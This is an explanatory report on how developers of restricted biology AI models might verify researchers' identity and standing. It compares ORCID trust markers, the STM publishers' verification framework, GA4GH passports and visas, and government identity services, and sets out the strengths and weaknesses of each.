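Researchers keep the same ORCID record when they change jobs, whereas a university login stops working soon after they leave. ORCID, short for Open Researcher and Contributor ID, is a non-profit organisation that gives each researcher a 16-digit number, called an iD, to use alongside their name, and a web page for their jobs, grants and publications. The iD distinguishes authors with similar names, such as several people called J. Lee who publish on the same virus, and a researcher who changes her surname can keep the same number.

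That purpose doesn't require ORCID to know anyone's legal identity. Anyone with an email address can register for free, without showing a passport, a job contract or a degree, so holding an iD proves neither legal identity nor employment. One person can also end up with two iDs. Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers for publications, warned in an early white paper that ORCID's plan to take data from both individuals and organisations was likely to produce duplicates. If an AI developer banned a user by iD, the user could register a new one, though the new record would start out empty.

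### Who writes each part of a record

A full record can be much better evidence than the number alone, because other organisations can add to it. Researchers can enter their own employment, education and publications, and ORCID's member organisations can add entries with the researcher's permission (ORCID, 2022). A label on each entry names its source. ORCID calls the entries that members add "trust markers".

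| Part of the record | Who can enter it | What it shows if someone other than the holder confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Name and biography | The holder | Nobody else confirms these |
| Email address | The holder, who then clicks a link | The holder could read mail at that address |
| Email domain | ORCID, from a confirmed address | The holder had an inbox at that organisation |
| Employment and education | The holder or the institution | The institution recognises the job or degree |
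| Funding | The holder or the funder | The funder made the award |
| Publications | The holder, a publisher or a repository | The publisher or repository links the work to this iD |
| Peer review and editorial work | The publisher | The holder reviewed or edited for a journal |

Only the researcher and ORCID's members can write to a record, and the membership terms commit members to adding accurate data. However, *ORCID Assertion Assurance Pathways* (Haak, Demeranville and Peters, 2018) points out that the label "Source: XYZ" could mean the researcher, a service passing on information for somebody else, or the organisation responsible for the information.

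Researchers can import publications and grants into their ORCID records themselves, and IOS Press' *Tips for researchers* recommends ORCID's "Search & link" tools for this. If J. Lee searches a database and claims a paper by a different J. Lee, the database has supplied accurate details of the paper but hasn't confirmed who wrote it. A developer would therefore want to know whether the publisher added a paper after its author logged in with her iD, or the researcher picked it from a list.

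Researchers also decide who can see each entry, so a record is more like a CV with some references attached than a personnel file. A developer shouldn't expect it to mention a dismissal or a finding of misconduct. Job entries can also go out of date, because an employer that wrote "postdoc, from 2023" has to come back and add an end date. According to *ORCID's record summaries make #TrustMarkers easy to see!*, each record has a summary with the date of its last update, but a recent date may only mean that a publisher has added a paper.

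### Verified email domains

ORCID can confirm some affiliations without any work by the employer. When a researcher adds her university email address and clicks the link ORCID sends her, she shows that she can read mail there. Other people usually couldn't see this, because fewer than 5% of users make their addresses public. ORCID therefore began to let users show only the domain, the part after the @ sign. It uses ROR, a public registry of research organisations, to match the domain to an organisation.

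A researcher can get this marker even if her university has never joined ORCID. But a university email address is weak evidence of what its holder does, and some universities let graduates keep theirs for life. The marker also shows only that she had access to the address on the day she clicked the verification link, and she may have left the university since. ORCID said it would add the date of verification, which a developer should check before relying on the domain.

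About 2.9 million active records had a verified institutional domain when ORCID introduced the feature, apparently in 2024. Outsiders probably couldn't see most of these domains at first, because each existing domain inherited the privacy setting of the full email address, usually "Only me". Domains from newly verified addresses are normally set to "Everyone", so the visible share should grow.

### What a website learns from an ORCID login

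Suppose Maria Okafor, the postdoc from the virology group, signs in to an AI developer's site with ORCID. The developer receives her iD, usually with the name on her record, and knows that she has just logged in to that account. This is better than asking her to type the iD into a form, because iDs are public and anyone can copy one from a published paper. But an account that somebody opened five minutes earlier would pass the same check. The developer apparently also can't ask ORCID for "high" identity assurance, as it could ask a university.

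The developer's software has to get everything else from the record. It looks up the iD and reads each entry's source as well as its content. Anyone may read and reuse the public entries, but the developer needs Okafor's permission to read those she shares only with "trusted parties". *New requirements to verify email addresses interact with sandbox's mailinator restriction* (2019), a thread for software developers, describes a working example. The operator of a hub that writes to ORCID records let some of the hub's administrators sign in with ORCID. The operator told them to share their email address with trusted parties, then fetched the verified address from the record in a separate request.

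Reading public ORCID entries is much easier for a private company than connecting to campus logins, because it doesn't need anyone's approval first.

### How often employers confirm a job

ORCID counted 10.65 million yearly active researchers and 1,518 member organisations in 70 countries in December 2025. Many researchers still don't have an iD, even at large universities. *Understanding ORCID adoption among academic researchers* (Porter, 2025) found that 72% of academics surveyed at 31 American research universities had one, while earlier studies had found between 3% and 42%.

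Few researchers with an ORCID record have an affiliation confirmed by their institution. SCImago Lab's *Institution-Asserted ORCID Affiliations as Indicators of Research Performance and Institutional Standing* (2026) analysed ORCID's public data file for 2024. In that file, 8.9 million records listed at least one affiliation, for a total of 12.9 million affiliation entries. Institutions had added 316,085 of these entries, or about 2.5%. Even if each of those belonged to a different researcher, institutions would have confirmed an affiliation for fewer than 4% of the researchers who listed one.

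The share varies a lot by region. The next table covers only the 9.2 million entries that SCImago Lab could match to institutions in its own rankings, so its overall share is slightly higher.

| Region | Entries added by institutions | All affiliation entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific | 27,109 | 226,888 | 11.9% |
| Western Europe | 197,666 | 2,494,544 | 7.9% |
| Eastern Europe | 12,409 | 522,227 | 2.4% |
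| Northern America | 32,051 | 1,637,622 | 2.0% |
| Africa | 3,779 | 258,570 | 1.5% |
| Middle East | 9,028 | 614,298 | 1.5% |
| Asia | 17,170 | 2,078,137 | 0.8% |
| Latin America | 8,749 | 1,217,878 | 0.7% |
| All regions | 307,969 | 9,246,830 | 3.3% |

Universities and colleges had added 3.9% of the entries that named them, compared with 0.9% for hospitals and other health organisations and 0.8% for private organisations. A drug company's biologist is therefore very unlikely to have this kind of confirmation. The quarter of institutions ranked highest for prestige had added 1.71% of their entries on average, about seven times the share in the lowest quarter.

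The Australian Access Federation's *Australian ORCID Consortium Year in Review 2025* reports that people had registered more than 244,000 iDs with an Australian email address, and that the consortium's members had added an affiliation to 32,972 iDs. This suggests that members had added affiliations to about 14% of Australian iDs, although the two groups may not match exactly. All 44 members had connected their systems to ORCID, so missing technology doesn't fully explain the low share. A university can use its connection to add publications without adding any employment records.

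### Two postdocs' records

Okafor shares her laboratory with Daniel Reyes, whose identity documents nobody at the university has examined. Their ORCID records might look like this.

| Entry | Reyes's record | Who added it | Okafor's record | Who added it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email domain | None visible | – | example.edu | ORCID, after an email check |
| Employment | Postdoc in virology | Reyes | Postdoc in virology | The university |
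| Funding | Two-year fellowship | Reyes | Two-year fellowship | The funder |
| Publications | Three papers on influenza | Reyes | Three papers on influenza | The publishers |

A stranger could have typed the entries in Reyes's record in ten minutes, so although they may all be true, a developer learns little from them beyond what Reyes wants it to believe. The developer could look up the papers and find that a Daniel Reyes wrote them, but it still wouldn't know that he was the same Daniel Reyes.

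Okafor's record would be harder to fake, and stealing it would probably be easier. Someone who got into her ORCID account would inherit every entry and could change the name on the record, because the account holder controls it. A developer that compared only that name with a passport would miss the switch, so it should also check the authors' names on the papers.

A forger who didn't steal an account would have to get false or misleading entries from several organisations. Publishers may be the easiest to fool. Paper mills are businesses that produce fraudulent papers and sell places on the author list, and some of these papers get into real journals. If a forger bought a place on one that did, the publisher could add it to his record, and the entry would accurately link his iD to a worthless paper.

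To get the employment entry, a person needs a real job, a dishonest administrator or a sham institution that ORCID has accepted as a member. The blog post *ORCID trust markers* notes that this makes ORCID partly responsible for judging the organisations that apply. *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* (2024), a report from the International Association of Scientific, Technical and Medical Publishers (STM), acknowledges that a member could falsely verify a researcher's claims. The label would show which member was responsible, and ORCID can delete false entries and expel a member that refuses to correct them. This deters established universities, which have a reputation to lose, more than it deters a shell organisation created for the purpose.

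The grant is probably the hardest entry to get, since the forger would have to either win a competition judged by experts or corrupt somebody at the funder. A developer could reasonably give more weight to a major funder's entry than to a dozen papers in unfamiliar journals.

### The publishers' identity framework

STM became interested in ORCID because its members have their own problem with fake scientists. Most publishers ask for little more than a working email address before letting someone submit or review a paper. An author can recommend a respected professor as a reviewer, give a Gmail address he controls as the professor's, and write a glowing review of his own paper.

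STM asked 12 publishers how often they found various tactics when they investigated fraud. Fake addresses from ordinary email services were the most common, followed by dishonest people using their own addresses. Stolen university accounts ranked much lower, and corrupt administrators at institutions came last. STM concluded that requiring a confirmed institutional identity could be a good defence. But the sample was small, and a corrupt administrator is much harder to notice than a suspicious Gmail address.

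The second item on that list suggests a limit of identity checks, because those people may have been who they claimed to be. Mulvany (2025) reports in *STM panel on identity* that an audience at an STM conference on research integrity took a similar view. They voted "bad humans" their biggest problem and considered fake identities a large but lesser one.

In March 2025 STM released a draft of its Researcher Identity Verification Framework for consultation. In the slides *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing*, Northover, the STM consultant who coordinated the work, judges each method by whether it shows who a person is, provides evidence of academic work, and gives publishers a way to hold someone responsible. An ordinary webmail address does none of these. The table summarises the other methods, using the assessments in STM's 2024 report.

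| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional email | The institution gave this person an inbox and can trace its use | The person's role is unknown |
| Login through the institution | As for email, sometimes with the person's role | Not available everywhere, and institutions may withhold names |
| ORCID with trust markers | Jobs, papers, reviews or grants that a named organisation confirms | A member could add false entries |
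| Passport or driving licence | Who the person is | Shows nothing about academic work |
| Phone or video call | Whatever staff can find out by asking | Takes too much staff time for routine use |

STM prefers proof of identity without evidence of academic work to an impressive record that might belong to someone else, because a named person can be held to account. That makes sense for a journal, which can retract a paper and report the author to his employer. It suits the riskiest biology features of AI models less well, because a developer can't take back a dangerous answer and a person planning an attack may not care about being identified later.

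### What STM recommends

STM's *New digital identity framework aims to strengthen research integrity in scholarly publishing* emphasises using existing institutional logins and ORCID trust markers before adding anything new. It also calls for publishers to offer other routes for people who have neither. Under the framework, each journal would assess its own risk and choose checks to match. Editors and guest editors need the most trust because they can accept papers, and co-authors need less than the author responsible for the manuscript.

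In the presentation *Balancing Trust and Accessibility*, Heard, a director at the engineering publisher IEEE, recommends separating sign-in from verification. This would work well for AI developers too. Reyes could keep using his existing account and confirm his university address once, as a separate step. The developer wouldn't have to rebuild its login system or force scientists to open new accounts.

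STM asks publishers to add trust markers as well as read them. When a publisher confirms a paper or a review, it makes the researcher's ORCID record more useful to the next organisation that checks it, including an AI company. In 2025, ORCID improved its support for entries on editorial work. These entries could be particularly informative, because a journal usually considers people's expertise before asking them to edit.

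STM can't require any of this. Northover's slides present the recommendations as ideas for discussion and leave each publisher to decide whether to adopt them. STM's 2024 report also raises the concern that researchers might move to the journals with the weakest checks.

### Little testing so far

Publishers have discussed these checks much more than they have run them. The Publication Plan, a news site for medical publication professionals, reported in *Restoring trust in science* (2025) that STM planned to work with early adopters to implement the framework. Heard advises publishers to pilot the checks with reviewers and editors first, because these groups pose a higher risk of fraud.

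ChronosHub, a company that makes software for submitting papers, has described a cautious plan to make verification optional, test trust markers and let authors reach their drafts whether or not they had verified themselves. It also considered giving badges to people who complete verification. ChronosHub's *Trust Through Verification* (2025) said that identity checks could improve research integrity but that their impact was "still a hypothesis".

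Five months later, Lloyd wrote in *Moving from Identifier to Identity for Researchers* (2026) that relatively little had changed. Lloyd belongs to STM's working group and runs a company that sells identity services, so he has an interest in wider adoption. He nevertheless described the use of trust markers and government documents as conceptual and in need of testing. In June 2026, STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026) still listed identity verification among the tools in development. An AI developer can use STM's reasoning but can't yet cite a measured fall in fraud to support it.

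Lloyd expects results mainly for economic reasons. Paper mills need large numbers of identities and can create Gmail accounts for almost nothing, so even a small extra cost per identity could make the business unprofitable. This argument is plausible for paper mills, but it doesn't apply to somebody who wants help making a weapon, because he needs only one account and might be willing to spend months getting it. For a developer, cheap checks are therefore more useful against attempts to open many accounts than against a patient individual.

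### Researchers the checks could exclude

The most serious objection to the framework is that it could shut out genuine researchers, especially in poorer countries. Many work at institutions that don't belong to an identity federation. Some have no institutional email address, and others use a personal one because they move between employers. STM itself raises this problem and insists that anyone should be able to contribute to the scientific literature, with or without an affiliation.

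In response, it proposes several routes. Researchers without a campus login or email address could rely on trust markers, and those with no markers could show a passport or have a trusted colleague vouch for them. If none of these works, a member of staff could phone them. Lloyd says these routes must be equivalent, "or we risk replacing an integrity problem with an exclusion problem".

The routes may not be equivalent in practice. According to SCImago Lab, institutions added only 1.5% of affiliation entries in Africa and 0.7% in Latin America, so the institutional route is weak in some of the places that need it most. Publishers' entries help established scientists there, since a journal can confirm a paper without the university's involvement, but a doctoral student who hasn't published yet would need a passport check or a colleague's word. STM has left open whether document checks are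 appropriate for publishing, given their cost and intrusiveness.

ORCID is trying to reduce the gap. It funded two new consortia in Africa in 2025, and verified email domains help researchers whose universities haven't joined. STM's last resort, a video call, might be more practical for an AI developer than for publishers. A developer that gives its restricted biology model to only a few thousand people can call the few who can't prove their affiliation any other way.

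### A record as supporting evidence

PhysioNet, a platform for sharing medical research data, already uses ORCID in a similar screening process. Applicants have to establish who they are before they can access its sensitive datasets, such as the hospital records in MIMIC. PhysioNet's *Trust Markers with ORCID* (2022) explains that linking an ORCID record can speed this up, and that reviewers look for entries from publishers and employers. The record helps reviewers decide whether to grant access, but having an iD isn't enough on its own.

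An AI developer could use ORCID the same way, after checking a passport and confirming a current affiliation. ORCID would add evidence of what the person works on, which neither of those checks provides. Three publisher-confirmed papers on influenza would distinguish Okafor from a payroll clerk and make it easier to judge whether a request about viral surface proteins fits her research.

Requiring an iD achieves much less. In *Publishers need more help to combat malicious academic networks*, published in Times Higher Education, an employee of IOP Publishing says the company now requires one from all its authors and reviewers but that this is "not enough". A fraudster can get one by opening a free account.

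A developer that demanded a full record instead would turn away legitimate scientists. Lloyd notes that fake identities tend to have either no publication history or an implausibly long one. The developer can investigate a long list of papers, but an empty record gives it nothing to check and is also normal for a first-year doctoral student or an industrial scientist whose employer keeps its results secret. If Reyes applied with only the entries he typed himself, the developer would do better to ask the head of his group about him than to reject him.

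## GA4GH passports and permission to use genomic data

Committees that control access to human genomes approve a named researcher for a particular project, which university logins and ORCID records don't do. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international body that sets standards for sharing genomic data, has designed a digital format for sending those approvals to the computers that hold the data. GA4GH calls each signed statement about a researcher, such as a committee's approval, a visa, and it calls the researcher's set of visas a passport.

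An AI developer could use this format to record who may use a restricted biology model. But researchers' existing visas would be of little help to the developer, because the committees behind them were protecting the privacy and wishes of the people who gave their data, and did not assess whether the researcher might misuse biology.

### One researcher and many committees

Suppose Maria Okafor, the virology postdoc, wants to know why influenza kills some healthy young people and needs the genomes of patients from three earlier studies. Such data are usually under controlled access, meaning a data access committee for each study decides who may use them. Okafor sends each committee a research plan. *GA4GH Passport standard for digital identity and access permissions* (Voisin, Linden and colleagues, 2021) explains that the committee must verify her identity and decide whether her research falls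 within the permitted uses of the data. She and her university then agree to terms of use. In 2021, the European Genome-phenome Archive (EGA), one of the main stores of such data, was handling decisions from 1,349 of these committees.

Each approval also has to reach the computers that hold the data, which the committee often doesn't run. According to slides published by Internet2 (2023), NIH used to copy its committees' decisions into several unconnected repositories, and researchers had a separate account at each and might have to log in five times. Terra, a cloud platform that hosts NIH data, relied on files of permissions until March 2026, a method that Mullen calls brittle and error-prone.

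GA4GH's format mostly solves the problem of delivering approvals. Okafor still has to get approval from three committees, but she can then use all three approvals in one place. Voisin and colleagues wrote that GA4GH would investigate whether a committee could do a lighter review of a project that another committee had already approved.

### From approval to access

If the first committee approves Okafor's project, the approval reaches the data in five steps.

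1. The committee records its decision in a database, usually one run by the archive that holds the data.
2. Okafor opens a cloud service that has a copy of the dataset. The service sends her to a broker, which asks her to log in, perhaps through her university.
3. The broker asks one or more visa issuers what they have about her. An issuer looks up the committee's decision, writes it out as a visa and signs it.
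4. The broker bundles her visas into a passport and sends it to the cloud service.
5. The cloud service acts as the clearinghouse, GA4GH's name for the party that decides whether to let her in. It checks the signatures and dates, ignores any visas it doesn't need and applies its own rules. If a required visa is missing or fails a check, it refuses access.

An AI developer would be the clearinghouse, so it would have to trust the committee that made the decision, the issuer that signed it and the broker that delivered it. A failure by any of them could let in the wrong person. Voisin and colleagues acknowledge that the standard doesn't help a clearinghouse decide whom to trust, so the developer would need its own list of acceptable committees and issuers, much as it would need to choose among eduGAIN's national federations.

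### The five types of visa

GA4GH's specification defines five standard types.

| Visa type | What it records | Who usually makes the statement |
|---|---|---|
| AffiliationAndRole | The researcher's role at an organisation | Her university or employer |
| AcceptedTermsAndPolicies | Agreement to a particular set of terms | The researcher or her organisation |
| ResearcherStatus | Recognition as a researcher under a named standard | Her organisation or a colleague |
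| ControlledAccessGrants | Permission to use a particular dataset or other object | A data access committee |
| LinkedIdentities | That two or more accounts belong to the same person | A service that saw her log in to each account |

The affiliation visa has the same weakness as a university login. Its standard values are "faculty", "student" and "member", so Okafor, whose university lists her as "staff", would probably appear as a "member", like the payroll clerk. Organisations can agree on more specific roles with GA4GH.

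The linking visa matters because the other visas may identify Okafor by different accounts. The committee might identify her by her archive account, while her university uses her campus login. A clearinghouse must not combine the visas unless a trusted organisation confirms that both accounts are hers.

### One visa decoded

The next table shows how Okafor's approval might look after software decodes it. The data are invented. A real visa gives each date as the number of seconds since the start of 1970.

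| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | https://visas.example-archive.org | The issuer that signed the visa |
| sub | 7f3k92 | Okafor's identifier at that issuer |
| iat | 9 November 2026 | When the issuer created the visa |
| exp | 2 March 2027 | When it expires |
| type | ControlledAccessGrants | The kind of statement |
| value | https://example-archive.org/datasets/flu-417 | The dataset she may use |
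| source | https://example-archive.org/committees/12 | The organisation that made the decision |
| asserted | 2 March 2026 | When it made the decision |
| by | dac | A data access committee decided |
| conditions | AffiliationAndRole is member@example.edu | Valid only with this other visa |

Okafor's name isn't in the passport. GA4GH tells issuers to leave out personal details that a clearinghouse doesn't need for its decision, so a developer that wanted her name would have to get it from the login.

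A visa has two dates because an issuer can create a new visa from an old decision. In GA4GH's example, a university official confirmed a researcher's affiliation in February 2019 and the issuer created the visa in January 2020. A developer that looked only at the later date would think the information was almost a year newer than it was.

The "by" field records what kind of authority made the statement. The possible values are "self" for the researcher, "peer" for a colleague with the same status, "system" for an organisation's database, "so" for a signing official who can bind the organisation, and "dac" for a data access committee. This is useful because a researcher's statement about her own status is much weaker evidence than one from a signing official. If the field is empty, the clearinghouse must treat the authority as unknown.

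However, the field is only as reliable as the issuer that fills it in. Voisin and colleagues published instructions that anyone with a Gmail account could follow to test the system. The tester applied for access to a dummy dataset with a one-line description, apparently got approval automatically, and received a visa marked "dac". This was harmless for a dummy dataset, but a clearinghouse can't tell from "dac" alone how carefully a committee read the application, or whether anyone read it.

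The last field makes one visa depend on another. If Okafor left her university and it stopped giving her an affiliation visa, the clearinghouse would have to reject her dataset approval, even if the approval hadn't expired.

### Registered access and the bona fide researcher

Committee review takes a lot of work, so GA4GH also proposed a lighter process, called registered access, for less sensitive data. A researcher qualifies once, based on her role, and can then use every dataset open to registered users without a committee reviewing her project.

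*Registered access* (Dyke, Linden and colleagues, 2018) proposes that someone should qualify as a "bona fide researcher" if their home institution confirms that they are a researcher, or if a person whose institution has confirmed them vouches for them. The second route is meant for people such as students, who may have no job title or publications. Someone who qualified through a colleague's word couldn't vouch for anyone else, and registered users would be able to see who had vouched for whom. Anyone who fitted neither route could ask a data access committee to consider their case.

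Dyke and colleagues considered using publications and researcher identifiers such as ORCID as evidence, but left both out of the main routes after people raised concerns about predatory journals and about whether a paper shows that its author is still active. Opinions differed. *Common Authentication and Authorisation Service for Life Science Research*, by Linden, Holub and colleagues, listed publications in recognised journals as a third way to qualify.

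The researcher must also promise, among other things, to respect any limits that participants set when they gave consent, to keep the data secure and not to try to work out who the participants are. A ResearcherStatus visa records that she is a bona fide researcher, and an AcceptedTermsAndPolicies visa records her promises.

Bona fide status is close to what an AI developer means by researcher standing, but it doesn't specify a field. The main European service that awards this status can do so because a university lists someone as "faculty", which GA4GH warns may mean anything from someone who does research to someone who works with students. A ResearcherStatus visa awarded this way contains no more information than the affiliation in an ordinary university login.

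Some data holders have asked for more. UK Biobank, a large store of health data and samples, required a CV, a list of peer-reviewed papers and contact details for the applicant's department, according to *Access Governance for Biobanks*. These would at least show which field the applicant works in.

Dyke and colleagues found it harder to decide which organisations could vouch for researchers than to verify individuals. A clinic or company might employ genuine researchers but have no process for noticing when one leaves. AI developers have the same problem when they let approved organisations choose their own users.

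### NIH's Researcher Auth Service

GA4GH approved the passport standard in October 2019. NIH uses it in its Researcher Auth Service, which logs researchers in to NIH data repositories and sends those repositories each researcher's data permissions. The service also enforces NIH's new requirement that researchers prove their identities.

According to NIH's *Researcher Auth Service (RAS) Project Service Offerings*, a data access committee or the repository decides whom to approve, and the service only passes on the decision. The permissions come from the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, NIH's main archive linking genetic data to health data.

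NIH created its own visa type for these permissions instead of using the standard one. It puts several approvals in one visa and gives more detail about each. Organisations can register custom visa types with GA4GH, but NIH's, registered on 30 June 2020, is still the only one in the registry.

NIH's published sample visa lasts 12 hours. Its "asserted" date matches its time of issue to the second. GA4GH allows this if the underlying database is up to date, but the date then shows when NIH looked up the permission rather than when the committee gave it.

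An AI company would have trouble getting NIH's visas. The service is for systems whose users want NIH data, but the company would be using it to decide who may use its own model. Partners also have to sign a security agreement and let NIH test and inspect their clearinghouses. NIH forbids partners to repackage its visas in another broker's passport, so the company couldn't get them through a European broker instead.

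### Life Science Login and REMS

The European equivalent is Life Science Login, a shared login for biological and medical research services. It launched on 11 April 2022 and took over the users of an earlier system run by ELIXIR, Europe's infrastructure for biological data. ELIXIR's system had 6,851 active users and 131 working services at the end of 2021 (Linden, Bucik and colleagues, 2022, *Access and User Management System for Life Science*). Those numbers have since grown to about 18,000 users and 230 services (Bucik, *Infrastructures in LS Login & LS Login usage*).

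Anyone can register an account, so any evidence that a user is a scientist has to come from the information attached to the account. AIDA Data Hub's *Life Science federation login*, for example, tells users of its service that they can sign in with Google, LinkedIn or Apple if their organisation isn't available.

Life Science Login can record someone at a company as an "industry-researcher", a category that ordinary university logins lack. This would help biologists at drug companies, but only if the company has a compatible login server or appoints someone to confirm who works there. As with MyAccessID, affiliations can be up to 12 months old. A developer can instead ask for the affiliations that came with the current login, or require the user to log in through a particular organisation.

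BBMRI-ERIC, a European network of biobanks, found that about 60% of its medical researchers used a fallback account instead of logging in through their employers. Some of their institutions weren't part of eduGAIN, and others belonged but sent too little information or a different identifier at every login. A developer that accepted only institutional logins through eduGAIN could exclude many hospital scientists.

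The approvals often come through the Resource Entitlement Management System (REMS), open-source software developed by ELIXIR's Finnish branch. A researcher fills in an application, attaches a research plan and lists the members of the group. REMS sends the application to the data access committee, records the committee's decision and passes it to the service that controls the data. According to *Common ELIXIR Service for Researcher Authentication and Authorisation*, the principal investigator applies for everyone on the project, and the data's owners can later withdraw access. Okafor might therefore have permission partly because her supervisor listed her on an application. Researchers have also used REMS to vouch for a colleague as a bona fide researcher.

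### Which visas researchers actually have

Most documented uses of passports are for controlled access. NIH and the European Genome-phenome Archive both issue visas for committee approvals. So does Autism Speaks, an American charity that has used passports since 2019 to control access to thousands of genomes from families affected by autism. GA4GH's *Towards Passport / AAI 2.0* (2026), which invites people to help plan the next version of the standard, credits the current version with making controlled-access data work across systems.

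Life Science Login's design covers all five types, including the affiliation and researcher status that an AI developer might want. But a service can use the login without reading passports. In 2021 only 32 ELIXIR services read them, including some still being tested, which is about a quarter of the number of working services at the end of that year. Bucik lists passports among BBMRI-ERIC's plans. *FAIR data retrieval for sensitive clinical research data in Galaxy* reported in 2024 that a popular analysis platform's tool for downloading data from the European archive didn't support passports.

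A developer that asked biologists for a ResearcherStatus visa would therefore be asking for something most of them have probably never heard of.

### Expiry and revocation

Every visa has an expiry date, and a clearinghouse can set a stricter limit of its own. One of GA4GH's methods lets a researcher in only if

current time + length of access requested < the earlier of (expiry date) and (decision date + the clearinghouse's maximum age).

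The visa in the table records a decision of 2 March 2026 and expires a year later. If the cloud service won't rely on decisions more than 270 days old, it can accept the visa only until 27 November. On 9 November, Okafor could then get access for a week but not for a month. If the service also required an affiliation visa, and that visa expired on 12 November, access would have to end by that date, so the service would refuse a week as well.

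Withdrawing a visa early is harder. The standard allows two technical forms of visa. With the first, a clearinghouse can check with the issuer whether the visa is still valid. The second is a finished, signed document, which NIH states nobody can revoke. GA4GH's *Changes Between Versions 1.0 and 1.2* proposes ending support for the first form after the current series of versions. If that happens, the main protection will be to make visas short-lived and stop issuing new ones to people who have lost permission.

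How long a visa outlasts a withdrawn permission depends on the issuer. If a committee withdrew Okafor's permission at noon, a visa like NIH's sample would expire by midnight. The test visa that Voisin and colleagues obtained from REMS was valid for 365 days. Life Science Login can fetch current permissions from REMS each time a user logs in, so Okafor's next passport would omit the withdrawn approval. But a service that had kept her old visa could go on accepting it for months.

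For a restricted AI model, a few hours would be a sensible maximum lifetime for a visa. The developer could then stop serving a user on the day the issuer withdrew approval, if it also made users log in again when their visas expired.

### A visa for a restricted AI model

The passport format could carry permission to use a model with little change. A ControlledAccessGrants visa can cover "a dataset or other object", so its value field could contain a web address that identifies the model. A developer that wanted to include more detail, perhaps a reference to the approved project, could register a new visa type, as NIH did. The conditions field could make the permission depend on the user's job. Voisin and colleagues suggest using passports for other kinds of sensitive data, though they note that wider use might mean handing the standard to an organisation that covers more disciplines.

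But permission to use a dataset is easier to enforce than permission to use a model for one project. A clearinghouse compares the address in the visa with the address of the dataset and opens only that dataset. If Okafor's approval covered only her influenza project, her visa would still give her access to a model that could answer questions about other viruses. The visa could link to the approved project, but the developer would still have to check whether her questions fell within it.

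Existing visas are also a poor guide to who needs such a model. An epidemiologist with permission to use five sets of cancer genomes may never have worked with a pathogen. A virologist who never needs human data would have no visas from these committees.

A committee's approval is still decent evidence of researcher standing. To get it, a person normally has to present a credible research plan and have an institution that will accept responsibility for the data, which is much harder than opening an ORCID account. A developer who could see that approval could reasonably count it in an applicant's favour, but shouldn't treat it as a judgement about biological risk. The committee might have approved the same plan for someone who also did worrying work on toxins that the application had no reason to mention.

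The next version of the standard may include passports for AI agents. GA4GH's *Verifiable Credentials infrastructure for Passports’ visas use* (2026) describes a way for researchers, and potentially AI agents, to prove their roles to genomic archives. This might let Okafor's software fetch data on her behalf, but it wouldn't establish whether she should have access to an AI company's model.

### Who would issue it

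Data access committees would be an obvious choice to review requests for AI access, since they already review projects and know how to record the result. For genomic data, though, they can compare a proposal with the limits that participants' consent places on its use. Reviewers of AI access would have no comparable document setting out which virology questions a model should answer for which people. They would have to judge how dangerous the work was and whether the applicant could be trusted with it, and a committee that knows about privacy and cancer genetics may have nobody qualified to do that.

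A body that already supervises work on dangerous pathogens would be better placed to review proposals. One candidate might be ERINHA, a European infrastructure for research on highly pathogenic microorganisms. It was among the 13 infrastructures in the project that planned Life Science Login. There is no sign that it has considered this role, but its staff would presumably understand a proposal to alter a virus better than most genomics committees would. A university's biosafety office could also review proposals from the university's own staff.

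AI developers could issue visas themselves. If Anthropic had vetted Okafor's project, it could record that in a signed visa, and OpenAI could decide whether to accept it. The Autism Sharing Initiative, a network of organisations that hold autism data, has planned a similar system in which each member keeps control of its own data but can choose to admit researchers whom another member's committee has approved. Biologists would need to make fewer applications, but one company's careless approval could give someone access to several models. Developers would therefore need to agree on a minimum review and tell one another quickly when they withdrew a visa.

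Developers might also copy the two tiers of access. Registered access could suit moderately sensitive features, such as help with common laboratory protocols. The user's institution would confirm that she was a researcher, preferably in biology, and she would promise to follow rules. Dyke and colleagues expected that an institution would probably discipline a researcher who broke such promises, as it would for plagiarism. That threat should deter most scientists with careers to protect. Somebody planning an attack would make the promises anyway, so the riskiest features would need a review of each project.

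Project reviews are slow and can take a lot of labour, as the number of committees at the European archive shows. AI developers have so far opened their least restricted biology models to far fewer people than use genomic data, so they could probably have experts read each proposal. They could record the first few hundred decisions in a spreadsheet. Signed visas would become worthwhile once a second company wanted to rely on those decisions.

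## Government identity services

A GA4GH passport doesn't include the researcher's name, and the name in a university login may not have been checked. Governments keep the records that establish a person's legal identity, and some now let people prove their identity once and reuse the result online. The main services for scientists in America and Europe are Login.gov, the EU Digital Identity Wallet and Britain's GOV.UK One Login. American agencies also use ID.me, a private company.

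An AI developer can't connect to Login.gov. The developer should be able to accept the EU's digital identity wallet, but as of early December 2026 few member states offer one, and EU rules may prevent the developer from requiring users to share their names.

### A virologist and a kitchen salesman

Suppose Elena Rossi is a virologist in Milan and her brother Marco sells kitchens. Both use genuine Italian identity cards to set up a government wallet, and the whole process works without error. If they apply for a restricted biology model, the developer learns for certain who they are, but not which of them has handled a virus.

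A stricter check would only make the developer more certain of both names. The developer would still need Elena's university, her publishers or a committee to confirm that she is the scientist.

A legal identity gives the developer some things that academic credentials often don't, the most useful of which is probably attribution. If somebody uses the model to plan an attack, the developer can give investigators a name instead of an email address, and people who know this may be less willing to try. But if a thief has taken over Elena's account, investigators will get her name instead of the thief's.

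The developer can also use an applicant's name and date of birth to check sanctions lists, where governments name people whom companies may not deal with. Many people share a name, so somebody has to review the matches. A clean result shows only that the applicant isn't on the lists searched, and Marco would presumably pass.

A legal identity makes it easier to limit each person to one account. A user banned under one ORCID iD can register another, but can't easily get a second legal identity. Two AI companies could also work out that they had banned the same person, which InAcademia prevents by giving each company a different pseudonym for the same user. The companies would still need a lawful way to share that information.

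### Login.gov, for government bodies only

The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to US federal agencies, runs Login.gov. According to *Partnering with Login.gov*, it has more than 100 million user accounts and serves over 50 federal agencies and states. Many of those account holders may not have proven their identity. Login.gov's *Rules of use* let people open an ordinary account at 13 but use identity proofing only from 18.

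A Login.gov user starts with an email address and a password. If an agency needs proof of identity, she may be able to use one-to-one face matching, which compares her face with a single photograph instead of searching a collection. An independent assessor certified this method at NIST's Identity Assurance Level 2 (IAL2), according to *GSAs Login to offer face recognition to customer agencies*, a forum's repost of a Nextgov news story.

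An agency can't determine from that certificate how Login.gov checked every older account. In August 2024, Biometric Update's *Login.gov records state level wins amid wider efforts to achieve IAL2 status* still described the service as struggling to meet NIST's standards. An agency that needs IAL2 should ask which verification route a user took and when.

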